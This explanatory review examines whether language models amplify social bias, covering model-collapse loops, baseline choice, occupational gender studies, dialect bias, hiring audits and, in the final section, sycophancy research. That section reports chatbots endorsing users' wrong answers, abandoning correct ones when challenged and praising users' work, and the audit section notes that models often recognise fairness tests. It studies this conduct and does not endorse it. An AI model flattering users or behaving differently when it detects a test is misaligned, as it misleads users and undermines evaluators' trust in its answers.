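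However, the models have still learned a wider range of answers than they give to a plain question. Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. But when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to list states with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. The same method, which they call verbalized sampling, restored the variety of Tulu 3's poems to about two-thirds of the base model's level.

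### What if models train on text from other models?

A small bias could also grow if new models train on the output of old ones, a loop that the parrot paper warned about. Taori and Hashimoto worked out when the bias in such a loop stays bounded. In each round, people contribute $m$ new examples, the current model labels another $k$, and developers train a new model on everything collected so far. They assumed that each model is more biased than its own training data by at most $\delta$.

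If the excess bias settles at some level $E$, then a share $k/(m+k)$ of the new data carries that excess, and the next model adds up to $\delta$ on top:

$$E = \frac{k}{m+k}\,E + \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias never exceeds this level, no matter how many rounds, as long as $\delta$ doesn't grow with the dataset. If models label 80% of the new data and $\delta$ is 2 points, a 70% share can rise to at most 80%. If people stop contributing, $m$ is zero and there is no limit. If the models reproduce their data faithfully, $\delta$ is close to zero and the loop adds little bias.

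In one experiment, half the images in a collection were of dogs. A program that was already good at recognising dogs identified only 0.8 percentage points more images as dogs after 90 rounds, even though models had labelled 80% of the new images. The program was also more accurate by then, because it had more data.

The result was much worse with the collection of activities from the cooking example. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, Taori and Hashimoto found that the first model labeled people as women 90% of the time, rising to 97% after 16 rounds. Activities that leaned toward men also became more male. But 20 of the 27 percentage points of increase came from the first model, before the loop began.

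They also ran the loop with GPT-2, which had to complete sentences, some of them toxic. They compared nucleus sampling with beam search, a method that looks for the most likely whole sentence, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search was larger than the formula allows, probably because beam search is not guaranteed to keep $\delta$ small.

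Toxicity, by contrast, fell from about 23% of the original completions to 14.5% of the first model's. It stayed at that level with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. This makes sense if favouring likely text strengthens whatever is already in the majority, since most completions weren't toxic. The parrot paper treated stereotypes and abusive language together, as things that models would amplify, but the same setting could make a model call nurses "she" more often and use slurs less often.

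Even with faithful sampling, models can lose content if each one trains only on the output of the one before. The rarest kinds of content disappear first, and the loss is permanent. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. It is different from mode collapse, which can happen to a single model.

For example, each sentence generated from the hospital word-pair table has a 1 in 5 chance of containing the word "thanked". In a set of four sentences, there is a 41% chance that none contains it, because $0.8^4 = 0.41$. If none does, a new table made from those four sentences can never produce "thanked", and neither can any later table made from the new one's output.

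Something similar would eventually happen to the 70/30 job if each generation were a table built from a fixed number of sentences produced by the previous one. The share of "he" would drift up and down at random until one pronoun disappeared. If many separate chains of models started at 70%, about 70% of them would end with only "he" and 30% with only "she". The average share would still be 70%, so the loop doesn't favour the stereotype on average, but every chain would become completely one-sided, more often towards "he".

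In practice, new text is added to the old text instead of replacing it, and this can keep models from getting worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. With the new stories alone, the models got steadily worse, and by the eighth generation one was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". The decline was faster when the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1. When they kept all the stories, the models stayed as good as the first or improved.

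They also proved a version of this for a much simpler kind of model, one that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If $C$ is the error of the first model, the error after $n$ generations is

$$C \times n \;\;\text{(replacing the data)} \qquad\quad C \times \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; C \times \frac{\pi^2}{6} \;\;\text{(keeping it)}$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its original size if each dataset replaces the last, but only about 1.6 times if the data accumulates. The $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its random errors add to the squared error in proportion to $1/i^2$. Keeping the old data matters more than the total amount. When Gerstgrasser's group discarded the original stories but generated enough new ones to replace them, the models still got worse, only more slowly.

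This makes the most alarming predictions about model collapse unlikely, since developers still have the text that people wrote before chatbots. It is less reassuring about minorities, because a model can have a low average error and still lose rare content. In the same study, models trained on accumulated data to generate faces still varied the gender but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) adds a filter to the loop that keeps only the generated data most similar to a limited reference sample. The rare group then shrank, even though the original data was kept and the loop as a whole was stable. When new data replaced the old, the group disappeared at two of the three sample sizes tested. The data was numerical and artificial, not text, but developers also filter what models write before training on it, and this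 filtering may threaten rare content more than the loop does.

### Is the model at fault, or the comparison?

Before looking for the cause of an amplified bias, it is worth checking that the bias has really grown. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its training data is public, so they could compare its output with the real thing. They asked for pictures of people in 62 jobs, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and estimated the share of women. For each job they then calculated

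$$|G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ is the percentage in the training pictures whose captions mention the job. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so engineers score 15. The average over all jobs was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

But people caption photos differently from the way researchers write prompts. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of pictures of female mechanics had captions that gave the mechanic's gender, compared with 30% of pictures of male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the fair comparison is with training pictures whose captions don't mention it either. Only 10% of the engineers in those pictures were women, the same as in the generated pictures.

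The apparent amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer:

| What they compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts with all captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
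| Captions with themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last row slightly understates the amplification, because more than half of the captions state the person's gender and the program nearly always follows them. For captions that don't state it, amplification is 2.05 points. Some amplification therefore remains, most clearly for two of the four prompts, but about two-thirds of the original effect came from comparing unlike things.

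A similar mistake is easy to make with text. People write "female engineer" more readily than "male engineer", so a count of all the engineers mentioned on the web would include many who are explicitly labeled as women. A model's continuations of "The engineer said that" should be compared with sentences that begin in much the same way. Zhang's test with US states has this weakness too. The number of times California appears on the web doesn't measure how often people answer "California" when asked to name a state.

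Other baselines can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in blanks in sentences about jobs and pronouns, then measured how much it amplified bias when predicting pronouns from jobs. The same outputs scored 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, and −0.125 against the real shares of men and women in those jobs in the United States. Only the Wikipedia comparison comes close to testing whether the model exaggerated its data, and that score is small, with a margin of error of 0.031.

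However, a fair comparison doesn't change what the public sees. Women appear in a quarter of the captioned photos of engineers and a tenth of the images Stable Diffusion produces when asked for an engineer. People who use the program instead of browsing the photos therefore see fewer women, even though it may have faithfully learned what engineers look like when the caption doesn't mention gender. Seshadri and colleagues show that the network isn't the main cause of this gap, but the gap could still be harmful.

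### When is amplification likely?

A model is likely to amplify bias when the text leaves a question open and something favours the most common answer, such as a low temperature, a judge who likes familiar wording, or a program that has to give a single best guess. The effect should be strongest for associations that hold in most of the training text but not nearly all of it, because a share of 99% has little room to rise. Training models on the output of earlier models makes amplification worse mainly when each model already exaggerates the patterns in its data, or when developers discard the original text.

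There is little reason to expect a model to amplify bias when it is a base model sampled at temperature 1 on text like its training data, when the prompt already answers the question, or when judges mark stereotypes down. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was right that models can amplify bias, but wrong to suggest that this follows from training on biased text. Most chatbots have had several kinds of later training that push in different directions, so researchers can't predict from the theory whether a particular chatbot is more biased than its data and have to measure it.

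Researchers can identify some of what makes a model biased even without the training text. If a model writes "he" for 70% of engineers at temperature 1 and 84% at temperature 0.5, the lower temperature accounts for the 14-point increase. If the base model and the finished assistant write "he" at different rates for the same sentence and temperature, the difference comes from what the developers did after pretraining.

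## What do measurements of bias in language models show?

Most studies of bias in language models use equal treatment as the baseline. A model is biased if it lowers its score for a job application when only the name changes, and researchers can test for this without seeing any training data. Such tests can't show whether a model amplifies bias, though. Fewer studies compare a model with employment statistics or surveys of people's attitudes, and very few compare it with the text it learned from.

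### Are models more stereotyped than the job market?

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift" and asked who was late. The grammar allows either answer. Each of the 15 sentences paired a job that people associate with men with one they associate with women. Swapping the jobs and the pronoun gave four versions of each sentence, and every model answered each version three times.

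On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to pick a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick a stereotypically male one when it was "he". Only 5% of their answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous. When the sentence included names that settled the question, such as "Mary, the doctor", the models were right at least 97% of the time. The stereotype therefore mattered mainly when the text left the question open, which is where amplification is most likely in theory.

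The models' explanations were unreliable. In one sentence about a professor and a teaching assistant, a model said that "he" meant the professor because "professor" was the closest noun. When the pronoun was "she", it chose the teaching assistant and gave the same reason.

Kotek and colleagues then compared the models' choices with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. For "he", the choices followed the ratings more closely than the employment figures (correlations of 0.67 and 0.50). For "she", the two correlations were similar (0.49 and 0.46). They concluded that the models exaggerated stereotypes about women's jobs beyond both the employment figures and the ratings, but found no such effect for men's jobs.

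The experiment shows that the models' answers were more stereotyped than the job market, which matters to anyone who reads them, but the models may not have learned an exaggerated stereotype. Suppose a sentence mentions a nurse and a doctor, then refers to one of them as "she" without any other clue. If women are 90% of nurses and 45% of doctors, "she" is twice as likely to be the nurse, so a model that answered in proportion would choose the nurse 67% of the time. A model that always gave its best guess would choose the nurse every time, even if it had learned the two percentages perfectly.

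A stereotype about age can be checked against census data. In the US census, working men and women have had much the same ages since 2009. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women nevertheless appear younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They also measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an older model from OpenAI, links 3,495 kinds of people, such as interns and chairmen, with gender and with age. The more strongly the model linked a kind of person with men, the more it tended to link that kind of person with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

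They then had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 jobs, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age the names suggest. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, it gave older applicants higher scores. Each additional year of age raised men's scores by only about 0.04 points more than women's, and young women scored higher than young men.

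ChatGPT exaggerates the age gap between women and men compared with the census, and Guilbeault and colleagues say that it amplifies the bias. But the gap in its training text could be even larger, in which case ChatGPT would have reduced the bias it learned. In photos on the film website IMDb, for instance, female celebrities are 6.5 years younger than male ones. Photos of film stars are a poor guide to how people write about accountants online, though, so they don't show that ChatGPT reduced the bias.

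### A direct comparison with the training text

The developers of OLMo 7B published all of its training text, so outsiders can measure amplification directly. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counted the male and female words in the training sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations. The researchers then had the model continue phrases such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and gave similar prompts, phrased as questions, to two versions of the model with further training. They counted the gendered words in the three models' responses, which totaled more than 3 million.

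Their main score measures how far the gender balance for each occupation is from an equal split. It is 0 for an equal split and 0.5 if every mention is of one gender:

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sample of the training text | 0.25 |
| Base model | 0.35 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 |
| After preference training as well | 0.25 |

Women were less common in the training text than in the real jobs, and only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The base model made women even rarer than they were in the training text. The parrot paper predicted this amplification, and the training text is the right baseline for measuring it.

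But much of the change was a general shift towards men, which isn't the same as a stronger stereotype. For personal care, one of the few kinds of work that the training text links with women, the score fell from 0.08 to 0.02, so the base model weakened the stereotype.

Part of the increase may also come from the method. Thaler and colleagues discarded responses that contained both male and female words, but they don't mention doing this for the training text. If a passage had two gendered words, each with an independent 75% chance of being male, 56% of passages would have two male words and 6% would have two female words. After the mixed passages were discarded, 90% of the remaining passages would be male, although only 75% of the original words were. The effect would be smaller in real text, where the gendered words in a passage often refer to the same person, but it would still be in the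 direction they found.

They report that temperature and other sampling settings made little practical difference, because the settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. But the share of women differs so much between occupations such as mechanic and secretary that occupation probably accounts for most of the variation. A lower temperature could therefore noticeably shift the share in every occupation and still explain very little of the total variation.

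### What does later training change?

After preference training, OLMo 7B wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. On average, its split between men and women was as far from equal as that of its training text, which favored men.

The data for the later training stages leans male. In the instruction-tuning data, 61% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations were male. In the preference data, the average imbalance toward men was 12.8% in the answers that judges chose and 20.4% in the ones they rejected. Preference training rewards whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If the chosen answers mention women more than the rejected ones do, training can raise the share of women above the level in either set.

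*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), a newer study, measured the change after each stage of training. Four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrote stories about people in 15 jobs, from prompts that gave the person's job and education but not their gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. For a job in which the base model wrote about women half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would mean women in 76% of stories. The margins of error for the three later versions overlap, so most of the change may have come from instruction tuning.

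For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the models wrote about women more often than would match women's share in US employment figures. This was true even of the base model, whereas the 2024 base model had written about women too rarely. The difference may come from the training data or the prompts, which also differed.

Later training had raised the share of women across occupations without removing the differences between them. Carpenters and mechanics were still much less likely to be women than secretaries and nurses were. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a similar pattern in how much expertise models showed when writing as people from different demographic groups. Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but barely changed which groups scored higher. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step made it less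 biased about occupations, but the remaining bias followed the same stereotypes.

The shift towards women also doesn't look like copying. In the instruction-tuning data for OLMo 3, female words are only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 jobs are associated with men. A system that reproduced the proportions in this data would have shifted towards men in those jobs.

The models' portrayals of people also differed more by education than by gender. Gadhia and colleagues used software to rate how favourably each story presented its subject. When the prompt stated the person's gender, the base model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations. It portrayed people with a degree more favourably than people without one, by 0.54. Researchers look for bias about gender and race far more often than bias about education, so bias about education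 could easily go unnoticed.

### Can a model pass the usual tests and still be biased?

Developers train models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, and on standard tests this has largely worked. When a question about two people didn't give enough information to choose between them, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this result and shows that GPT-4 does much worse on less direct tests.

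Researchers adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into pairs. The prompt gives a list of words and asks the model to write "black" or "white" next to each one. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, such as "horrible". They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19 of them. Larger models tended to be more biased.

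They also asked the models to make small decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give the management workshop to Ben. The models were again biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test.

The word test probably overstates racial bias. English speakers use "black" for bad moods and bad days as well as for people, so a model could match "black" with "horrible" without any reference to race. In the same study, the bias was weaker when the prompts used names of African origin instead of the word "black". The decisions about named people don't have this problem and are closer to what people use models for. But they force the model to give the two people different roles, so it can't treat them alike.

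Language models can also show bias in response to a writer's dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired texts in African American English, including one that starts "I be so happy when I wake up", with texts in standard American English. In some pairs, both texts had the same meaning. The researchers asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what the writers were like, without mentioning race.

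The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly linked with African American English were all negative. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the strongest associations were all positive. The models also linked speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Appalachian English and garbled text didn't produce the same pattern, so a general penalty for nonstandard writing can't fully explain it.

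Hofmann and colleagues compared the models with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that go back to 1933. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than those in any of the surveys. This gap may not be amplification, because people in the surveys described a group by name, while the models described writers from their dialect. People today also judge speakers of the dialect harshly. In an experiment the study cites, listeners rated a speaker who used it as more criminal and less educated. The fairest comparison would be with how people today describe the writers of the same texts. The study is strong evidence that the models had a serious bias, but it does little to show that the bias was worse than people's.

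Both studies suggest that training changed how models answer direct questions about race without changing much else. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024) gives a likely reason. Later training mostly changes a model's responses to the kinds of prompt it covers, and the new preferences largely disappear on other prompts. It also warns that researchers haven't agreed on which prompts to sample, so it isn't hard to design a test that shows a large effect.

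Later training can make a covert bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to avoid prejudice with versions that hadn't had this training. The trained models showed more bias in word association and were less likely to represent race in their early layers when a prompt was ambiguous. Sun's group think that when a model doesn't represent race, its training against racist answers isn't triggered. This explanation fits the results, but it also supports a less alarming reading of the word test. If a model isn't representing race when it matches "black" with "horrible", it may be responding to the colour.

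### Why do hiring audits disagree?

Bias in language models is most likely to end up in court when the models are used in hiring. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the largest US companies use, must face claims that it discriminates against Black applicants, women and older workers. But researchers who test language models on job applications have found bias in both directions, and sometimes none.

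Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the method economists use on human employers. They wrote pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively white name. For each application, the model output a yes or no to a phone interview. They tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured applicants with white names. It treated both applicants the same in 94% of pairs, but accepted only the white one in 953 pairs and only the Black one in 443. The gap was 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in a large experiment on real employers. This comparison is loose, because the importance of a gap depends on how many applicants get an interview. In an older experiment, employers called so few applicants that a gap of 3.2 points meant applicants with white names got 50% more calls.

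Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5 had favoured men.

Other researchers changed the task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked about pay as well as hiring, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had names with ones that didn't. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical emergencies. The results differ widely:

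| Audit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Accept or reject one applicant | Favoured white and male names by about 2 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Accept or reject one applicant | No clear gap, or favoured Black names by up to 3 points and women by up to 5.8 |
| Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 | Match two people with two jobs | Tended to give white names the higher-status job |
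| *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* | Choose whom to interview, with realistic details | Favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points |
| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Decide on hiring and pay | Up to three times as likely to hire women, but recommended paying them less |
| *Fairness Is Not Enough* | Score résumés | Names raised scores in some models and lowered them in others |
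| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate, accept or rank applicants | No clear gap |

The choice of model explains some of this. OpenAI's smaller models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues attribute such changes to later training. That is plausible, given what happened to OLMo, but they didn't test base models, and a single model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023.

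Audits of the same model can produce different results depending on their design. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

The amount of bias probably depends on how selective the task is. A model that accepts nearly every applicant has little room to favour anyone, but one that may accept only the top 10% has to choose between people who are almost equally good, and a name can affect the choice. This may be why realistic job details produced gaps as large as 12 points. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't work in those settings, but editing their internal activity to remove the information about race and gender cut the gaps to under 2.5 points.

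Models may also draw on different things they have learned when answering questions about hiring and pay. A hiring decision looks like a test of fairness, and later training covers such tests. A suggested salary is closer to a prediction of what someone earns, and women earn less on average. This would explain how a model could favor a woman for a job and still recommend paying her 89 cents for every dollar it would recommend for a man.

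Bai's job-matching test forces the model to make one candidate the executive and the other the secretary. GPT-4 also wrote both candidates' profiles before choosing. If it wrote a weaker profile for the Black candidate, it could have based its decision on the profile rather than the name. The result is biased either way, but only bias in the decision would affect an employer who gives a model real résumés.

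Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate the effect of a study's design from that of the model. A study of charity applications had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran used over 40,000 requests to look for the same reversal in three areas, including hiring. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, Black names had a rating advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, about half of what the charity study had reported and too small to pass their test.

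They also found that the models can usually identify an audit. When a model had to rank four applications that were identical except for names from different races, it always ranked them as tied. It did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When the researchers asked what these requests were for, the models' answers brought up testing for fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for applications of varying quality. Audits that change only a name may therefore measure how a model behaves in an obvious test, though a tie is also the right answer for identical applications.

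The order of the applications affected the rankings about as much as any demographic difference. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places on average. In another check, rewording the instructions seemed to make the models rank candidates with Black names lower, but Vohra and Ravikiran then realised that the two groups of names had been on different applications. The effect disappeared when both groups of names were on the same applications.

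Their result is reasonable evidence that the newest models have no large bias for or against the names that auditors usually test, but it doesn't prove that the models are fair. They had only 12 basic profiles for each area, and their test reliably detected the large biases they had planted in the data but not the smallest ones. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one found in the charity study, but they couldn't for lending or medicine. Names are also a weak signal, and testing dialect might have given a different result.

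### Do models flatten the differences between people?

A model can portray a group favourably and still make its members too much alike. Gadhia and colleagues found this to some extent in OLMo 3 stories when they specified the person's gender. They measured how much the content varied among stories about the same kind of person. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men. After each later stage of training, stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than in the base model. Stories about women were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after instruction tuning, but not clearly more varied than in the base model after the next two stages. When the model chose the gender, this difference in how much variety increased for men and women largely disappeared.

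In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) tested whether models flatten the differences between cultures. He gave six open-weight models a 36-item questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty, authority and fairness. The models answered it 50 times as a person from each of 19 places, and he compared their answers with those of real people. People's views on loyalty and authority varied a lot from place to place, but Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied much less. Mistral 7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable between places for 34 of the 36 items.

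His conclusion that language models "systematically homogenize moral diversity" isn't true of all the models he tested. Qwen2.5 7B gave clearly different answers for different places on all but two items, and its answers were the closest to people's overall. It did better than the version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. All the models did badly on Japan, but some matched South Africa and Nigeria quite well. The exact distances are hard to interpret because one is 4.3, and two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4. They may be totals for several values.

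The test also measures how well a model imitates someone from a given country, which is different from the outlook it shows when it isn't asked to play a part. The same distinction applies to politics. Münker cites earlier research in which instructions alone didn't reliably make a model's answers match the spread of people's ideological positions. A model could fail at this because it has a strong slant or because it attributes a bland average view to everyone.

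Neither result shows that a model amplified a political or cultural slant in its training text. To show that, researchers would need to know how common each view is in the text, and views are harder to count than pronouns. Flattening is also a different fault from amplifying a stereotype. A model that attributes the most common Nigerian opinion to every Nigerian exaggerates what is typical of Nigerians, while a model that attributes the same answers to people from every country removes the differences between them.

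### How much of the amplification claim survives?

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was right that language models pick up social biases from text. The base version of OLMo 7B linked jobs with men and women much as its training data did, and much of that pattern remained after later training. A model can treat names equally and still rate people differently based on their dialect, so the recent hiring audits don't show that developers have solved the problem.

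The evidence that models *amplify* the bias in their training data is much weaker. The OLMo 7B comparison supports this claim for one small base model from 2024, and its counting method may have inflated the effect. The other studies don't compare their results with the training text. They often find large effects, but these could come from faithful copying of that text, from a rule that always picks the likeliest answer, or from later training.

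The claim that language models amplify existing bias is often wrong about the direction of bias in finished chatbots. Later training made both OLMo 7B and OLMo 3 write about women more often, although the base version of OLMo 3 already overrepresented women relative to employment figures. Most of the later models in Gao's audit also favoured women. Favouring women or Black applicants is still unequal treatment, and a rejected applicant has the same reason to complain, but it doesn't exaggerate the old prejudice. Developers probably introduced or strengthened this favouritism unintentionally when they trained the models to be helpful and inoffensive.

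In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can develop new biases, not learned from human text, while trying out different choices. If so, even perfectly balanced training text wouldn't guarantee an unbiased model.

Researchers could test amplification properly with OLMo 3, because its training text is public too. They would need to compare the base model's output at temperature 1 with training sentences that begin like the prompts, then repeat the comparison after each later stage of training.

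## Why do models agree with their users?

Hiring audits test for bias towards a group, but a chatbot can also be biased towards the person using it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model also answers 6, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts that as "genuine agreement", even if the model adds that the question was insightful. Answering 5 because the user believes 5 would be sycophantic. To tell the two apart, researchers need a baseline, usually the answer the same model gives when the user expresses no opinion.

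### Four kinds of sycophancy

A model can adopt an opinion that the user has stated. In early tests, the user stated views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question about the same subject. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) extended this to facts and tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When the user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, a chatbot that could name the real author also attributed it to Plath.

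Ignorance doesn't explain why models agree with users who are wrong. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes a test with sums that were clearly wrong. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums nearly every time. When the user endorsed a wrong sum, all the models tended to endorse it too.

A model can also give up a correct answer when the user objects. When Sharma's group replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. This objection contains no evidence, but according to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), it can lead a model to correct its own mistakes if the model may reason before it answers again. The benchmark SycEval therefore counts the two kinds of change separately. As *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains, a change from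 a right answer to a wrong one is "regressive" and the reverse is "progressive".

Praise for poor work is harder to measure, because people disagree about quality. Sharma's group avoided the problem by asking chatbots to comment on the same poem, argument or solution to a maths problem more than once, first with no opinion from the user, then with the user claiming to like it, dislike it or have written it. The chatbots were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

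Finally, a model can approve of something the user did. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for this "social" sycophancy, uses posts from the online forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. On average, eight models approved of the user's behaviour in 42% of the cases where the strangers had condemned it. The rate ranged from 18% to 65% across models.

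When sycophancy is measured against other people's opinions, a model that is lenient with everybody also looks sycophantic. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) therefore asks a model to judge the behaviour of an unnamed narrator, then presents the narrator as the user. If the verdict softens, general leniency can't be the reason.

### Do judges prefer agreement?

The usual explanation is that models learn to agree during preference training, because judges like agreement. Sharma's group looked for this in Anthropic's training data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as being truthful or matching the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each feature affected the judges' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the stronger features, but judges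 also favored truthful answers.

The researchers then used 266 common misconceptions to compare answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Human judges also chose the truthful answer less often as the misconceptions got harder.

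This is close to a worst case, because the researchers picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer, and the human judges couldn't look anything up. The judges also weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so they may have chosen the agreeing answer because it convinced them rather than because they enjoyed the agreement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, found a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human judgments:

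| Data | Winning answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Winning answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The user was right in many of these cases, so the judges had good reason to prefer agreement. The three collections differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's judges favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's disfavoured it by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that judges teach models to flatter. The data do show that the preference for agreement is usually slight, but even a slight preference can be enough to teach a model to flatter.

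### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. When judges see one answer of each kind, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time.

1. As in the earlier example with pronouns, the judges' preference becomes a gap in reward. The gap is the logarithm of their odds, $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.20$.
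2. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. If $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, the odds grow 7.4 times.
3. The odds of agreeing were 20 to 80, or 0.25. They are now about 1.86, so the model agrees 65% of the time.

If $\beta$ is 0.05, the model agrees 93% of the time, although the judges were almost evenly split.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. The result depends heavily on how often the model agrees with the user before training. If it gives the correct facts such high probability that it agrees only once in 1,000 answers, the same training that raised agreement from 20% to 65% would raise it to just seven in 1,000.

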